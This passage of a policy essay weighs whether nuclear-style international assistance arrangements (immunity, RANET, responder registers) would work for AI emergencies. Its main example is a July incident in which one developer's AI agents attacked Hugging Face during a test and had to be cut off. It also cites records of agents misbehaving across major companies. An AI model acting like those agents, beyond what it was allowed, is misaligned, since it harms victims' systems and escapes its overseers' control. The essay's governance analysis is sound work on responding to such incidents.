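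Immunity modelled on the nuclear treaty would help with part of this. France could promise not to prosecute a foreign analyst for handling French users' data. But that promise would not bind regulators in other countries, who might object to the same analysis of their own users' data. It also would not protect the analyst from the law at home. Showing export-controlled technology to a foreigner may count as an export even when nothing leaves the country, which American lawyers call a deemed export. An American who shared such technology with French colleagues during an emergency might therefore need a licence from the US government, even if France had granted immunity.

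The nuclear liability rules would also fail to cover much of the work in an AI emergency. They apply only to harm on territory the requesting state controls, so they exclude the Munich hospital and would exclude an analyst at a desk in Canada. Remote help is the exception in most of the nuclear missions with detailed accounts, but it would probably be the norm in an AI emergency. France has rejected the nuclear liability rules and might well reject a copy of them for AI, so France and the United States might have no such rules between them even for work on site.

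Companies also have reason to oppose immunity for responders. A nuclear helper needs protection from lawsuits by people it might injure, and a government can reasonably accept that risk for its citizens in return for help. A developer whose secrets a responder leaked could lose far more than it gained from the response, and would want to be able to sue. OpenAI allowed METR to quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning, so it probably would not have opened its records to foreign responders it could not sue.

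An immunity clause could also protect the company that caused the emergency. The best helpers after the July incident were engineers from OpenAI, which had caused it. If they had gone to France under the nuclear rules, France would have had to bear claims for damage they caused while helping. Their immunity would not have covered the earlier test, but lawyers could have argued for months about where the test ended and the help began. An AI agreement should therefore exclude the developer that caused the incident from any promise to bear helpers' costs.

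Agreements like those under the EU Cybersecurity Reserve seem to fit better. They can limit what a firm owes for an honest mistake while keeping it liable for a leak. Hugging Face's choice of model suggests that bringing the analyst's tools to the data would be an even simpler protection. A responder who works on the victim's computers, with a model that runs there, takes no data home and so faces much less liability.

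### Why a fully signed plan may come too late

The main intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Even the fastest nuclear team in the published cases took a day to arrive, and RANET asks all the states involved to sign a plan before it activates a team. In its hypothetical case of State E, the teams start work six days after the request. On that timetable, a French request on 11 July would have brought help on 17 July, four days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off.

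OpenAI and METR agreed on their terms on 29 July, nine days after OpenAI linked the two cases. They worked in the same country, both wanted an investigation, and no government had to sign. When they began negotiating is unclear, so nine days is at most a rough guide to how long it took. Involving two foreign ministries, an export licensing office and a data protection authority would probably have slowed the agreement.

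Some kinds of help can still be useful days or weeks later. The investigators started 16 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended and still produced a valuable report. The urgent tasks were to find out whose agents were attacking and to stop them. One phone call between people with the right information and authority might have been enough for both. RANET already distinguishes between the two kinds of help, since it requires no plan for information or simple advice. An AI version could do the same and add a round-the-clock contact at each large developer. In Paris the developers promised to build ways to shut down models within their control, including during tests, and these contacts would need the authority to use them.

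Governments could also agree on most of the plan beforehand. Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of an amendment to the treaty that protects the ozone layer. American officials had a draft ready years before governments accepted it in 2016, which made the final agreement quicker. Governments could likewise prepare a standard text on confidentiality, payment and access to records before an incident required it. Getting them to sign in advance is harder, because a government may not want to commit itself before it knows which company and which rival are involved.

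Some permissions, such as wider access to AI models, matter more than the plan. Safety filters blocked Hugging Face's first attempts at analysis, and METR ran into similar filters until OpenAI removed them. OpenAI (2026) reports that by 21 July it had brought Hugging Face into a programme that gives defenders wider access to its models. If every country's official responders had such access before an emergency, they would not have to spend time proving who they were during one. Criminals could steal this access, so a developer would have to check each user, which is another reason to arrange it early.

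### The case for a pool of registered responders

Hugging Face was an unusually capable victim because it employs AI specialists, owns the computers to run a large model and had an alarm system that detected the attack. A health ministry in a small country may have none of these. It is more like the hospital that has never seen a radiation burn, and it has as much reason to borrow help it will rarely need.

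With a register, that ministry would know whom to call. States could list people who can analyse an attack by AI agents, staff who can help rebuild a network, or a tested model on computers that need no internet connection. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) already scores countries on whether their emergency plans cover AI, whether they have held exercises with AI scenarios since 2024 and whether they have handled real incidents. The same criteria could be a first test of which countries belong on the register, though a country with an excellent plan may still have no experts to send.

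Demand for AI missions would probably be higher than for nuclear ones. METR has documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving at all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious cases, or at least to review the findings. Three people were barely enough for one incident, and two simultaneous incidents would need a larger group. Few of the cases would justify an international mission, but investigating them would give the people on a register regular practice, which nuclear teams often lack.

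Starting would also take little effort. RANET began with capabilities that countries already had, after a stricter network had attracted almost no members. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which fifteen to twenty senior officials at a time played a cabinet facing an AI crisis. Similar exercises could easily include a request for help from one of these governments to another.

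### The case against the comparison

Critics can reply that a register would list the wrong people. Nuclear expertise is spread over dozens of regulators, laboratories and hospitals, most of them public, but Wilkinson and colleagues point out that private companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail. Anyone with a detector can also measure radiation, and the IAEA runs a system that collects and maps measurements, whereas no neighbouring country can measure what agents are doing in a company's data centre. Even if a team from five governments had arrived at Hugging Face on the first day, it might not have known whose agents it was fighting.

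Supporters of a pool can partly answer this by pointing out that the victim's own systems also need specialists, whose help does not depend on the developer. Hugging Face traced the attack, closed the gaps and rebuilt its computers before OpenAI got in touch about its agents. A weaker victim would have needed outsiders for all of this. The critics are still right about stopping the agents, because a government needs either the developer's consent or the legal power to compel it, and a register of experts does not provide that power.

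Rivalry is a second difficulty. Many of the most capable potential helpers are in the United States and China, and each country would suspect the other's team of collecting secrets. Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights. But rivals have helped with the same emergency before. American and Soviet doctors both went to Brazil in 1987, during the Cold War, and Hugging Face used a Chinese model in an investigation that led to an American company.

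These examples are less reassuring than they seem. The doctors in Brazil saw patients but had no access to military secrets, and the Chinese model ran on Hugging Face's computers without any Chinese staff. The examples suggest that rivals can provide medicine, equipment and software more easily than they can send people to work on sensitive systems. Middle-sized countries may find it easier to help each other. France, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan signed the same declaration in Paris and could start a pool without waiting for the United States and China.

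AI also has no counterpart to the IAEA, which has decades of experience dealing with governments that distrust each other. Any office that received requests would learn which networks were weak and which companies had lost control of their agents. Defenders of the idea can say that the EU runs its Reserve without a global agency, and that Ukraine doubts the IAEA's neutrality but keeps asking it for help. A small office could keep a list of contacts without holding anyone's secrets. But it would be much less useful than the IAEA in a dispute because it could not check the facts on site.

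The last objection is that nobody has agreed on what an AI emergency is. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. In *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a humanitarian worker asks who would decide that an incident had become an international emergency. Without an answer, governments might argue about whether an incident counts as an emergency while the AI agents involved keep operating.

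The Assistance Convention does not define a radiological emergency either, which weakens this objection. An exact threshold is necessary if states have a duty to act, or if an agency may order a company to stop. It is much less important for a voluntary loan of experts, for which the "alert" category of Gomez and colleagues would probably be enough. The office would still need a way to turn down trivial requests, since AI causes many more small problems than radiation does.

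A more worrying precedent is the spread of sexual deepfakes made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. At the peak, Grok produced roughly 6,700 such images an hour without the consent of the people shown, according to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite. Just Security called it an easy case, because some of the images showed children and no country protects such material, but concluded that the global response had still failed. A pool of responders would not have changed much, because governments already had experts who could recognise the images and needed a foreign company to change its product. The July incident had the same weak point, since the victim could defend itself but only the developer could end the attack at its source.

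France and the United States could test how serious this weakness is without a treaty. In an unannounced exercise, a French official would receive invented attack records and try to contact the American developer whose agents appeared in them. The organisers would record how long the official took to reach someone who could identify the agents, and then someone with the authority to stop them. If both took an hour, governments could concentrate on helping victims who lack Hugging Face's skills. If the official was still being passed between offices after three days, governments would need to fix that before enlarging the register of experts.
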